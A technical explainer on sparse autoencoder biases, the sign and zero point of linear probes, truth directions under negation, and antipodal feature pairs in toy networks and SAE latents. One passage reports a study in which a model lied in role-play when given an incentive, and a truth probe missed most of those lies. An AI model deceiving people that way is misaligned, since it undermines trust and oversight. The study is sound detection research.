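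Subtracting the shared vector can also have side effects. A February 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a cluster of very rarely firing latents with similar encoder directions, and attributed it partly to the subtraction. Some neurons in the network were nearly inactive, so subtracting the vector left an almost constant value at their entries. The encoder could use weights on those entries as an extra negative bias, and latents that trained in this way became similar to one another.

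### The decoder bias and the mean

The mean is a convenient starting point for the decoder bias, but it is generally not the best final value. With squared error as the reconstruction loss, the best b makes the reconstruction errors average out to zero, since moving b could remove any constant error that remained. Averaging the decoder's equation over all inputs then gives

mean(x) = b + mean(z₁)v₁ + mean(z₂)v₂ + …

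This also holds at an optimum with tied biases if training also adjusts the encoder biases, because they can cancel the effect of moving p. Without encoder biases, it may not hold exactly. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) assumes data with the same structure, a fixed decoding bias plus non-negative features that are often 0.

Because the activations are never negative, b equals the mean only if the average contributions of the latents cancel. In the example at 10% prevalence, the mean along d is 3.2 and the concept's latent contributes 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 on average. If no other latent writes along d, b must be at 3.0, the average position of inputs without the concept. If b stayed at 3.2, the SAE's reconstructions of those inputs would be 0.2 too high on average, and the latent couldn't correct this because it can only add to the position along d.

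An SAE trained on centred data still needs a decoder bias. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean of the training activations so that the SAE learns variation around the average instead of a shared offset. After this step, the inputs without the concept in the example average −0.2 along d, so the ideal decoder bias there is also −0.2.

The geometric median can estimate this empty point better than the mean does, but the advantage can disappear in high dimensions. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which in the example is about 3.07, closer to 3.0 than the mean is. *Breaking the Block* (2025) computes the geometric median of SAE training data with the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the data points, giving less weight to points farther from the current estimate. Suppose that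 differences unrelated to the concept put every input at a distance of about 20 from the centre. A gap of 2.0 along d then hardly changes the distances, so all inputs get nearly equal weights and the geometric median lies at about 3.2, like the mean.

Simon and colleagues nevertheless use the geometric median by default because it worked better than the mean on some models. Its main practical advantage may be that it is less sensitive than the mean to a few extremely long activation vectors.

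*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also gives a theoretical case for the geometric median. It analyses an idealised SAE that finds the best activations for each input without an encoder. If this SAE has as many latents as it needs and the sparsity penalty is very small, its optimal decoder bias is exactly the geometric median. This doesn't contradict the value of 3.0 above, which assumes that one latent represents one feature and that features add. In Dorrell's limit, every ray of data points starting at b can have its own latent, so a combination of two features may get one latent instead of two.

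### The flip identity

The empty point depends on which state of the concept counts as empty. Ignore the spread in the example, and let z be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The position along d is then

3 + 2z = 5 − 2(1 − z)

The left side starts at 3.0 and adds 2.0 when the concept is present, while the right side starts at 5.0 and subtracts 2.0 when it is absent. An SAE can implement the right side with a decoder bias of 5.0 along d and a latent with decoder direction −d that fires when the concept is absent. This latent's activations are also never negative. If the concept is present 10% of the time, both versions have the same mean, since 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 and 5.0 − 0.9 × 2.0 are both 3.2.

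The two versions reconstruct every input equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. With ten such features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally accurate descriptions, each with its own decoder bias and choice of directions.

When the feature is present in 10% of inputs, a sparsity penalty breaks the tie in favour of the latent that represents presence. The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which average 0.2 for that latent and 1.8 for the one that represents absence. A penalty on the number of active latents has the same effect, because the presence latent is active on 10% of inputs and the absence latent on 90%. In a TopK SAE, the absence latent would take up one of the k places on those 90%.

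If a concept is present in 90% of the training data, the SAE should instead put its presence into the bias and learn a latent for its absence, because this now gives the lower loss. For example, if nine tenths of the training text were in English, the decoder bias would probably include a contribution from English and the latents would represent other languages. SAEs trained on the same network but with different data could therefore learn latents with opposite directions for a concept, even if the network represents the concept in the same way.

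Dorrell derives a more general version for data that vary along a single axis. With a small penalty, one latent is enough if more than half of the inputs share the lowest or highest value, and simulations confirmed this. Otherwise the optimum has two latents with opposite decoder directions. One value of a two-valued feature always covers at least half of the inputs, so a single latent is enough, and the bias should sit at the more common value.

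### Features that are always on

As a concept's prevalence approaches 100%, less of it remains for a latent to represent. At 99%, a latent for the concept's absence has an average activation of 0.02. At 100%, that latent never fires, and the SAE needs no latent for the concept because the decoder bias supplies the full 5.0.

When a feature is always present but varies in strength, only its constant part moves into the decoder bias. If a latent's activation ranges from 1.0 to 4.0, one can subtract 1.0 from every activation and add the latent's decoder vector v to the decoder bias. The reconstruction stays the same and the sparsity penalty falls. An optimal latent must therefore reach 0 on some input, as Dorrell points out. For such a feature, an activation of 0 means that the feature is at its weakest level in the training data, where it may be far from absent.

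An analyst who searches the latents for an always-on feature won't find it, even if the network uses it. Setting every latent to 0 doesn't remove the feature either, because the SAE then outputs b, which contains it.

Trained SAEs don't always reach this optimum. In Simon and colleagues' experiments with a large γ, the latents learned much of the mean before the bias did, so part of a constant offset could remain in latents that fire on nearly everything. Such a latent may mean that training did not move the bias far enough, although dense latents can have other causes.

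*Tokenized SAEs* deliberately moves more information into the bias by giving the SAE a separate decoder bias for each token in the vocabulary, looked up from the current token. Whatever is always on for a given token can go into that token's bias. The latents then measure deviations from what is usual for the token, so the same feature can have a different zero on "bank" than on "river". The post reports a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1.4B, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

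### Data with a different mean

A trained SAE uses the same biases on new data. If every activation vector moves by t, each latent's pre-activation changes by e·t, whatever the input contains. In the running example, suppose a latent fires above 4.0 and all inputs move up by 1.5 along d. Inputs without the concept now average 4.5, and if they are normally distributed, the latent fires on about 84% of them. If all inputs instead move down by 1.5, inputs with the concept average 3.5, and the latent misses about 84% of them.

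Dorrell measured something close to this by applying an SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to other layers, using the same text. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.14 at layer 8 to 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.77 at layer 4. At layer 10 it was 1.38, which is worse than always outputting the mean. One latent that fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84–99% at layer 10, depending on the position in the text. Another normally fired on 6–38% of the first 40 tokens, but on all of them at layer 6.

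These latents no longer carried information about the features they tracked at layer 8. But feature directions and the amount of variation can also change between layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the shift in the mean. Replacing each layer's mean with the layer 8 mean before applying the SAE would help separate the causes.

Such a correction isn't always right, however. Suppose the activations for each kind of input stay the same, but the concept's prevalence rises from 10% to 50%. The mean along d then rises from 3.2 to 4.0. Shifting the new mean back to the old one would lower every input's value along d by 0.8, so inputs without the concept would average 2.2 and inputs with it 4.2. The latent that fires above 4.0 would then miss about a third of the inputs with the concept, although it needed no correction.

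The aircraft SAE avoids this error because its evaluation reuses the mean of the training data. Reusing that mean would be wrong if the constant part of the activations had shifted, rather than the concept becoming more common. Labelled examples can distinguish these two cases, though the mean alone can't, because inputs without the concept should still average 3.0 if it has only become more common.

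## What the negative side of a probe means

A linear probe's reading can be negative, unlike a ReLU latent's activation. In a probe for happiness, a negative reading could mean three things. The concept may be absent, as in a train timetable; it may be denied, as in "she was not happy"; or the text may express its opposite, as in "she was miserable". Someone who isn't happy need not be miserable, but a researcher who labels texts as "happy" or "not happy" gives all three the same label.

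To include an opposite in the running example, let the concept be happiness. Happy texts average 5.0 along d and neutral texts 3.0, as before, and sad texts average 1.0. The examples that a researcher compares with the happy ones form the contrast class. If a probe puts its zero at the midpoint between the two classes, the choice of contrast class gives these readings:

| Contrast class | Midpoint | Sad | Neutral | Happy |
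|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sad texts | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Half neutral, half sad | 3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If a probe is trained to separate happy texts from neutral ones, sad texts look like a strong absence of happiness, although the training data contained no sad texts. If it is trained on happy and sad texts instead, neutral texts land on the boundary. A reading of −1.0 is typical of neutral text on the first probe, but on the second it corresponds to a text halfway between neutral and sad.

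### Two features that look like one axis

The example assumes that happiness and sadness are the two ends of one line, but a network could instead have a separate feature for each. Suppose that in two dimensions neutral texts lie at (0, 0), happy texts at (2, 0) and sad texts at (0, 2). The difference in means between happy and sad texts is (2, −2), and the readings along this direction are 1.41 for happy texts, 0 for neutral texts and −1.41 for sad texts. Their order and even spacing are the same as if happiness and sadness were the ends of one line, so the readings can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

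The displacements from neutral can distinguish a true axis from two separate features. In this example, they are (2, 0) for happiness and (0, 2) for sadness, so the cosine between them is 0. On a true axis, happiness and sadness lie in opposite directions from neutral, so the cosine is −1 even if their distances from neutral differ. If sad texts averaged 2.0 along d instead of 1.0, the cosine would still be −1, although neutral texts would no longer be at the midpoint between happy and sad.

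The difference matters for texts that are both happy and sad, such as a fond obituary. With two features, such a text can lie at (2, 2), where its reading is 0, the same as for a timetable. The difference also matters for steering, because subtracting (1, −1) from a neutral activation moves it to (−1, 1). Its reading is then −1.41, the same as for sad texts, which lie at (0, 2), but no text in the example has a negative amount of happiness.

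*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses "negative interference" to describe cases where the presence of one feature lowers the reading of another. If the happy-minus-sad direction is used as a probe for happiness, each unit of sadness lowers the reading by 0.71. A probe along (1, 0) avoids this and reads 0 for both sad and neutral texts.

The cosine test depends on the choice of neutral texts. Suppose happiness and sadness form a true axis, with positions 2 and −2, but the happy and sad texts also use more emotional language than the neutral ones, which shifts both groups by 2 in a second, perpendicular direction. Their displacements from neutral are then (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and the cosine is again 0. This is the previous arrangement rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. So a cosine of 0 shows that the three groups don't lie on one line, but it doesn't show whether the two dimensions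 are "happy" and "sad" or "happy versus sad" and "emotional".

Sampling error can also distort the cosine. Both displacements subtract the same neutral average, so any error in that average pushes them in the same direction. If three equally large groups differed only by noise, the cosine would be around 0.5. Using a separate sample of neutral texts for each displacement removes this bias.

### Which end is positive

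The labels determine the sign of a supervised probe. Swapping them turns w·x + b into −w·x − b. Similarly, in difference in means, reversing the order of subtraction flips the direction. The positive side represents the class that the researcher labelled 1, and the negative side represents whatever the other class contained.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. Each vector comes from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped images, from random examples. Its sign is therefore well defined, but the random examples have no single meaning. A negative reading means that an input is more like the random examples than the striped images, which is at most evidence that stripes are absent.

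Methods that don't use labels usually find a line but don't determine its sign. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, and the variance along v is the same as along −v. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies a related method, singular value decomposition, to the differences between the activation vectors of paired true and false statements, and identifies the truth direction only up to sign. The decomposition depends on each difference δ only through δδᵀ, which stays the same if δ becomes −δ. Finding the line therefore doesn't require knowing which statement in each pair is true, but telling its two ends apart does.

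Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same ambiguity. It trains a probe on pairs such as a statement and its negation, and requires the probabilities the probe assigns to the two to add up to 1 without both being near 0.5. If a probe with output p meets these conditions, so does one with output 1 − p, which classifies every statement the opposite way. Choosing the wrong probe turns 90% accuracy into 10%, so a researcher needs a few labelled examples or some other information to tell which one is right.

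### Statements that contain "not"

Even when a probe is trained on labelled data, the meaning of its direction can reverse when the type of input changes. Researchers found that probes trained to separate true from false affirmative statements failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced the failure to a second direction.

They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated each by inserting "not". For each statement, they recorded the activation vector of the final token at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They then modelled this vector as

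x ≈ μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors G and P, which they fitted by least squares, are the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The formula implies these signs:

| Statement | Truth | Side along G | Side along P |
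|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | Positive | Positive |
| Paris is in Australia | False | Negative | Negative |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | Positive | Negative |
| Paris is not in France | False | Negative | Positive |

A negative value along G means the statement is false, while a negative value along P means it names the wrong country, whether or not it contains "not".

Bürger and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each direction separates true from false statements. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher projection than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement has a higher projection than every true one. On topics left out of training, G scored close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. P scored close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

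To check whether two directions are enough, they subtracted μ and averaged the activations of the true and false statements separately for each dataset. Two principal components explained more than 60% of the variance among these averages, and had cosines of 0.98 and 0.97 with G and P. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" produced no third large component. Five other models had the same two-dimensional structure. However, the two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so they cover a small part of what the layer represents.

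The formula also explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails. Its direction is roughly G + P, and along this direction the gap between true and false negated statements is

(G + P)·(2G − 2P) = 2(‖G‖² − ‖P‖²)

If G and P are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements at all. If P is longer, the probe reverses them.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a reversal only at some layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, while those from middle layers worked well on both. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers G explained more than P. The researchers conclude that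 the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the network's processing.

They think that probes in the early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. But polarity alone can't explain the reversal, because every statement in the negated dataset contains "not", whether it is true or false. A feature for whether the city and the country belong together would explain it. The network could compute this match first and combine it with "not" in later layers. Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" fit this account. Bürger and colleagues found that they separate along G but not along P, and two numbers don't belong together the way Paris and France do. Bürger and colleagues instead suggest that the network treats these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

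A reversal can occur without a truth feature. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicts the truth of statements from short word sequences, without using activations. On a new dataset, such a classifier's accuracy sometimes fell well below chance, because wording associated with true statements in the original data was associated with false ones in the new data. But wording doesn't explain all the successes of truth probes. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the wording-only classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish words, while earlier probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark scored 0.96 and 0.99.

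The zero point can also be wrong on new data when the direction and its sign carry over. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses the position along G and adjusts its boundary for polarity. When they held out the affirmative statements about cities, G separated true from false perfectly, but the classifier got about 200 of the 1,496 statements wrong, nearly all of them false statements classified as true. They also tested the classifier on the model's replies in role-play scenarios, some of which gave the model an incentive to lie. G separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, but the classifier's accuracy was 94%, and most of the errors were lies classified as truthful. In both tests, the boundary was too far toward the false side.

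### Neither true nor false

A probe with two classes, true and false, has no output for a statement that the network doesn't know to be either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases. A statement is true if the network's knowledge gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and "neither" if both lack it. Under these definitions, a lack of support for a statement doesn't count as support for its negation.

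One study tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For statements that were neither true nor false, it used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Difference-in-means probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let the probes abstain when uncertain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", each against the other two classes. The "true" and "false" directions were less opposed than they would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, in which case their cosine should be near −1. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions two vectors span, averaged 1.93 for the best-performing method, while a single line would give 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models don't encode truth and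 falsehood symmetrically.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since the third class can change both directions. Suppose true statements lie at (2, 0), false ones at (−2, 0), and statements with invented names at (0, 3), where the second axis represents unfamiliar words. The difference in means between true statements and the other two classes is (3, −1.5), and for false statements it is (−3, −1.5). The cosine between these is −0.6 rather than −1, even though true and false statements differ along only one axis. A better third class would be real statements that contain familiar names but on which the network has no information.

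### Opposites chosen in advance

Some studies define both ends of the line. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one that matches a behaviour and one that doesn't. They projected the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat onto the line through the average activations for the two kinds of answer, then rescaled the positions so that the averages were at 1 and −1. The symmetry around 0 comes from this rescaling, so it isn't evidence about whether the network represents the two answers as opposites.

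In datasets where steering worked well, the two groups formed tight, separate clusters around their averages, and where it worked badly the clusters were wide and overlapped. Across all datasets, adding the steering vector made the desired answer less likely, relative to the other one, for about a third of the questions. Braun and colleagues had no neutral answers, so we can't tell from their data whether neutral activations lie near 0 or whether the two groups' displacements from neutral are opposite.

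Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that a concept determines a direction only when paired with its antagonist. Earlier work compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most of the others were negative, so the resulting vector for "calm" largely captures pleasant versus unpleasant, and it changes when the list of emotions does. Comparing calm texts with anxious ones specifies the intended contrast.

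They therefore had two language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts, such as honesty and deception. The stories in each pair shared a setup, with one story for each concept, and the difference between the mean activations for the two concepts gave the concept's vector. To find examples in chats and web text, they computed the cosine between this vector and each token's activation vector, and read positive values as the concept and negative values as its antagonist. A cosine with raw activation vectors is measured from the all-zero vector, so in the running example even sad texts would appear to express happiness.

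Scherbakov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by ranking texts separately for each concept, since a constant offset hardly affects the order. They then marked the five tokens in each text with the largest absolute cosines, which do depend on the zero. A language model judged whether at least one marked passage expressed the intended end, and accepted about half of the candidates. Still, in every combination of model and text source, at least 1,000 of the 1,036 pairs had an accepted example for each end. The negative side of these directions therefore usually picks out something recognisable as the antagonist, at least among the most extreme texts.

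Steering had less even effects in the two directions. At the highest strength tested, moving Qwen3-8B toward the antagonist made 47.0% of its responses highly repetitive, compared with 16.6% for equal steps toward the concept. The figures were 19.1% and 5.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.9% and 0.6% for Gemma 2 9B. This difference doesn't rule out a single axis, because ordinary responses may not start halfway between the two ends, and later layers may respond differently to equal changes in opposite directions.

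The cosine test would be more direct, but it needs neutral texts. The language models already write both stories from a shared setup for about $0.48 per pair of concepts, so a third story that expresses neither end would be cheap to add. Keeping the setup, style and characters the same would also avoid most of the differences in language that can make a true axis look like two features.

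## Antipodal pairs in networks and in dictionaries

A network can save space by placing two unrelated features, say cats and tax law, in opposite directions along one line, so a cosine of −1 between two displacements from neutral doesn't prove that the concepts are opposites. Elhage and colleagues found such antipodal pairs in their small networks in 2022. SAEs also often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, though these can have a different cause.

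The small networks compress a list of feature values x and then try to recover it. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The equations are

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where h is the activation vector, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b contains one bias per feature. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

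### Two features on one dimension

Suppose there are two features and h is a single number. With W = [1, −1] and no biases, h equals x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, but when both are present they partly cancel, so the first comes out too weak and the second disappears.

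Storing two features as an antipodal pair depends on the ReLU. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce the output (0.8, −0.8), an error as large as the signal. The ReLU changes the −0.8 to the correct value of 0, so interference that pushes an absent feature below zero causes no error.

The main alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the average value of the other. If both features are equally important and each is present with probability p, the average squared error of this solution is p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal solution makes errors only when both features are present, with an average squared error of p²/3, so it is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 10%, its error is about a ninth of the alternative's. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with different values of p and different importances, and found that the best solution switches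 abruptly between the two.

The antipodal solution works only because feature values are never negative. If x₁ could be −0.8, h would be −0.8 too, and the network would output 0.8 for the second feature. A feature with positive and negative values, such as longitude, needs both sides of the line. The experiment shows that non-negative features can share a line, but it isn't evidence that features in real networks are non-negative, because Elhage and colleagues used only non-negative values in their data.

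The features in this experiment are also independent, so two features on the same line need not be related in meaning. If the features for cats and tax law shared a line in a language model, a negative projection on the "cats" direction could mean that the text is about tax law, rather than about some opposite of cats.

### Five features in a pentagon

With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on how rare the features are. If they are all usually present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, the network represents the four most important ones as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it represents all five as directions that form a pentagon.

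Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.309. The other two directions are 144 degrees away, with a cosine of −0.809. If all directions have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the five readings are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the two positive ones, so both neighbours seem to be weakly present. A bias of −0.309 on every feature reduces those two readings to zero, but it also lowers the first feature from 1 to 0.691. Weaker features lose a larger share of their value. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.191, and anything below 0.309 becomes zero. The network itself therefore needs a threshold, and a small positive reading no longer means that a feature is present.

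Longer feature vectors can make up for part of the loss. If their squared length is 1.447 and the biases are −0.447, a value of 1 comes out as exactly 1, but 0.5 comes out as only 0.276. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiments at a larger scale and found an average squared length of about 1.40 when 160 rare features shared 20 dimensions. The extra length may be compensating for the same loss.

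Features can also share directions because training stopped too early. Bal gave one network as many dimensions as features, so no feature had to share. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features still overlapped with others after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent, and interference between features that occur together can be useful. In the pentagon with biases of −0.309, suppose two neighbouring features both have the value 1. Each output is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1, so the leak from one feature cancels the bias on the other, and the network recovers both. If two features that aren't neighbours both have the value 1, their interference and the biases bring both outputs down to 0, while the absent feature between them appears at 0.309. So it helps to put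 features that often occur together next to each other.

Prieto and colleagues found such arrangements in the same kind of network trained on real word statistics, where x recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text. The network could hardly recover the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the recovered values explained more than half of the variance for "Beatles", and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When a similar passage didn't contain "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

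Antipodal pairs can still form when features are correlated. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 synthetic features whose correlations followed a circle, like those between months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, enough for each of six pairs to have its own, it formed antipodal pairs instead. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

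### Which parts of a network read both signs

In the toy model, only ReLU outputs read h. An ordinary ReLU neuron in a larger network works similarly. If it reads along d, it is inactive on the negative side, so a second neuron that reads along −d can use that side for something else.

Attention, which moves information between tokens, has no such filter. It uses dot products to set how much one token draws on another, and a linear map to copy the information. If cats and tax law are represented by opposite directions on the same line, an attention head that copies "cats" from some tokens will copy a negative amount of it from tokens about tax law. Any component that reads the copy must then handle the negative values.

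The unembedding is also linear, so a text about tax law would lower the scores of words about cats. This does little harm if those words were improbable anyway, since their probabilities can't fall below 0. But a network can also learn to suppress particular words. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found 114 latents in an SAE from the last layers of Gemma 2 2B that selectively promote or suppress next tokens with the same first letter. A latent that suppresses words starting with R writes a negative amount along the direction that promotes them.

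Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activation is φ(g·x) × (u·x), where x is the activation vector the neuron reads, g and u are weight vectors, and φ is close to 0 for clearly negative inputs. The first factor determines whether the neuron is active, but the second can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its output vector on some inputs and subtract it on others. An analyst who looks only at the inputs with the largest positive activations will miss those on which the neuron subtracts its output vector.

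The case for antipodal packing is therefore strongest where features are read mainly by ReLU-like neurons. Elsewhere, negative interference adds error, and a line is more likely to hold one signed quantity than the toy model would lead us to expect. It is not yet known how often real networks put unrelated features on the same line.

### Opposite latents in sparse autoencoders

Since latents in most SAEs can't be negative, an SAE may need two of them to represent one signed quantity. Sun and colleagues found many pairs with nearly opposite directions among dense latents, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They measure the pairing with an antipodality score. For latent i with encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction vᵢ, the score is

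sᵢ = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all other latents j

If both cosines are −0.95, their product is about 0.90. Scores rose strongly with density, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and in several layers.

The product is just as high when both cosines are 0.95, so two nearly identical latents would also get a high score. To check for this, Sun and colleagues recorded each latent's encoder and decoder cosines with the largest absolute values. Scores approached 1 only when both were close to −1. This check could miss a near-copy if the latent also had an even closer opposite, but that latent would still belong to an antipodal pair. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the latents in a pair point in opposite directions, but not that they have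 opposite meanings.

To test whether dense latents are an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the activation vectors at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents still appeared. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

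This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't explain why they come in pairs. Imperfect training could also still explain some of them. Some dense latents were closely aligned with the SAE's decoder bias, in the same or the opposite direction, and may hold part of a constant offset that training didn't move into the bias.

### Why one variable can need two latents

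The rule Dorrell derived for data along a single axis implies that antipodal pairs can appear even when training works perfectly. In his model, decoder directions have length 1, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 2λ times the sum of the activations, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

When λ is very small, the best decoder bias b is the median of the data, because reconstructing an input at position x requires an activation of |x − b|, and the median minimises the average of these distances. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, the median is that value, and one latent pointing upward can reconstruct all the others. If the median is between the lowest and highest values, there are inputs on both sides of b, and the SAE needs one latent for each side.

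The happiness example shows how much this depends on the data. Ignore the spread, so that sad texts lie at 1.0, neutral texts at 3.0 and happy texts at 5.0. Two different mixtures of texts give these average activations:

| Sad, neutral, happy | Bias at 1.0 | Bias at 3.0 | Latents needed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 2.0 | 1.2 | Two |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 | One |

In the first mixture, one latent fires on happy texts and another on sad texts. In the second, a single latent activates at 2.0 on neutral texts and 4.0 on happy texts. The network represents the texts the same way in both cases. An analyst with the first SAE might conclude that happiness and sadness are separate features, while an analyst with the second would find one latent that fires on everything except sad texts.

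When λ is small but not negligible, Dorrell derives the same rule by working out when a second latent would reduce the loss. In this derivation, a share q of the inputs lies at the lowest value and one upward latent represents the rest. For an input at distance r from the bias, the loss (r − z)² + 2λz is smallest at z = r − λ, so the reconstruction of every active input is too low by λ. The best bias makes the errors average zero, so it rises until the reconstructions of the inputs at the lowest value are too high by λ(1 − q)/q.

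A second latent, pointing downward, could correct that error. It would have to pay the same penalty, however, so it reduces the loss only if the error is larger than λ. This means

λ(1 − q)/q > λ

which holds when q is below one half. At q = 0.9 the error is λ/9, so a second latent isn't worthwhile. At q = 0.4 it is 1.5λ, and the SAE should add one. (The flip identity covers the case where most inputs share the highest value.)

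Two latents are always enough for data on a line, even if the data includes a cluster of extreme values. A line has only two directions, and latents with the same direction can divide an activation between them without changing the loss. When Dorrell trained a model with ten latents on such data, only two had non-zero activations.

The model also implies that no latent should fire on more than half of the inputs. If a latent fires on 70% of them, moving the bias slightly along its decoder direction lowers its activation on that 70%. The other 30% then need a small activation from a latent with the opposite direction, but total activation still falls. Dorrell thinks this matches the results of Sun and colleagues, who describe dense latents as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens. However, they also mention earlier reports of latents that fire on more than 50%. If the SAE had exactly this loss, such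 latents would be evidence of imperfect training.

The model penalises the sum of the activations, but most of the SAEs in which Sun and colleagues found pairs did not. These were TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents, and the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope*, which penalise that number. The rule can change under a penalty on the number of active latents. Suppose 40% of texts are sad, 30% neutral and 30% happy. With the bias at sad texts, a single latent represents the feature, the average activation is 1.8, and the latent is active on 60% of texts. With the bias at neutral texts, a pair represents it, the average activation is 1.4, and one of the two latents is active on 70% of texts. A penalty on the sum therefore favours the pair, while a penalty on the number of active latents favours the single latent.

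A penalty on the number of active latents can still favour pairs when a quantity varies smoothly and most of its values lie near the middle. With the bias in the middle, neither latent needs to be active for small deviations in either direction. So the model probably also explains why pairs form in these SAEs, but not the exact 50% limit.

According to Dorrell, the pairs that Sun and colleagues found disappear with AbsoluteTopK, an activation function that keeps the largest activations by absolute value and allows negative ones. This is the most direct evidence that each pair represents one line in two halves. If pairs were mainly a symptom of failed optimisation, there would be no particular reason to expect them to disappear when latents can be negative.

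### One latent credited with two features

An evaluation can also make the reverse mistake and credit one latent with two opposite features. In July 2026, Bal reported several cases in SAEs trained on a toy network whose features were known. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, representing the 22 most important and dropping the other ten. Bal then used a TopK SAE with 128 latents, four active at a time, to try to recover the features from the activation vectors.

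A common way to score such an SAE is to match each feature to the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine and count the feature as recovered if that cosine is at least 0.90. The SAE recovered all 22 features by this measure. Bal then presented each feature on its own 500 times, and for two of the features the matched latent never fired.

One of the two was feature 8, whose best match by absolute cosine was latent 78, with a cosine of −0.9997. The same latent was also the best match for feature 1, with a positive cosine, and it fired every time feature 1 was present. The network had stored features 1 and 8 as an antipodal pair, so one line matched both almost perfectly, but the latent could fire on only one side of it. The second case was another antipodal pair, and a worse SAE with 13 active latents had three more.

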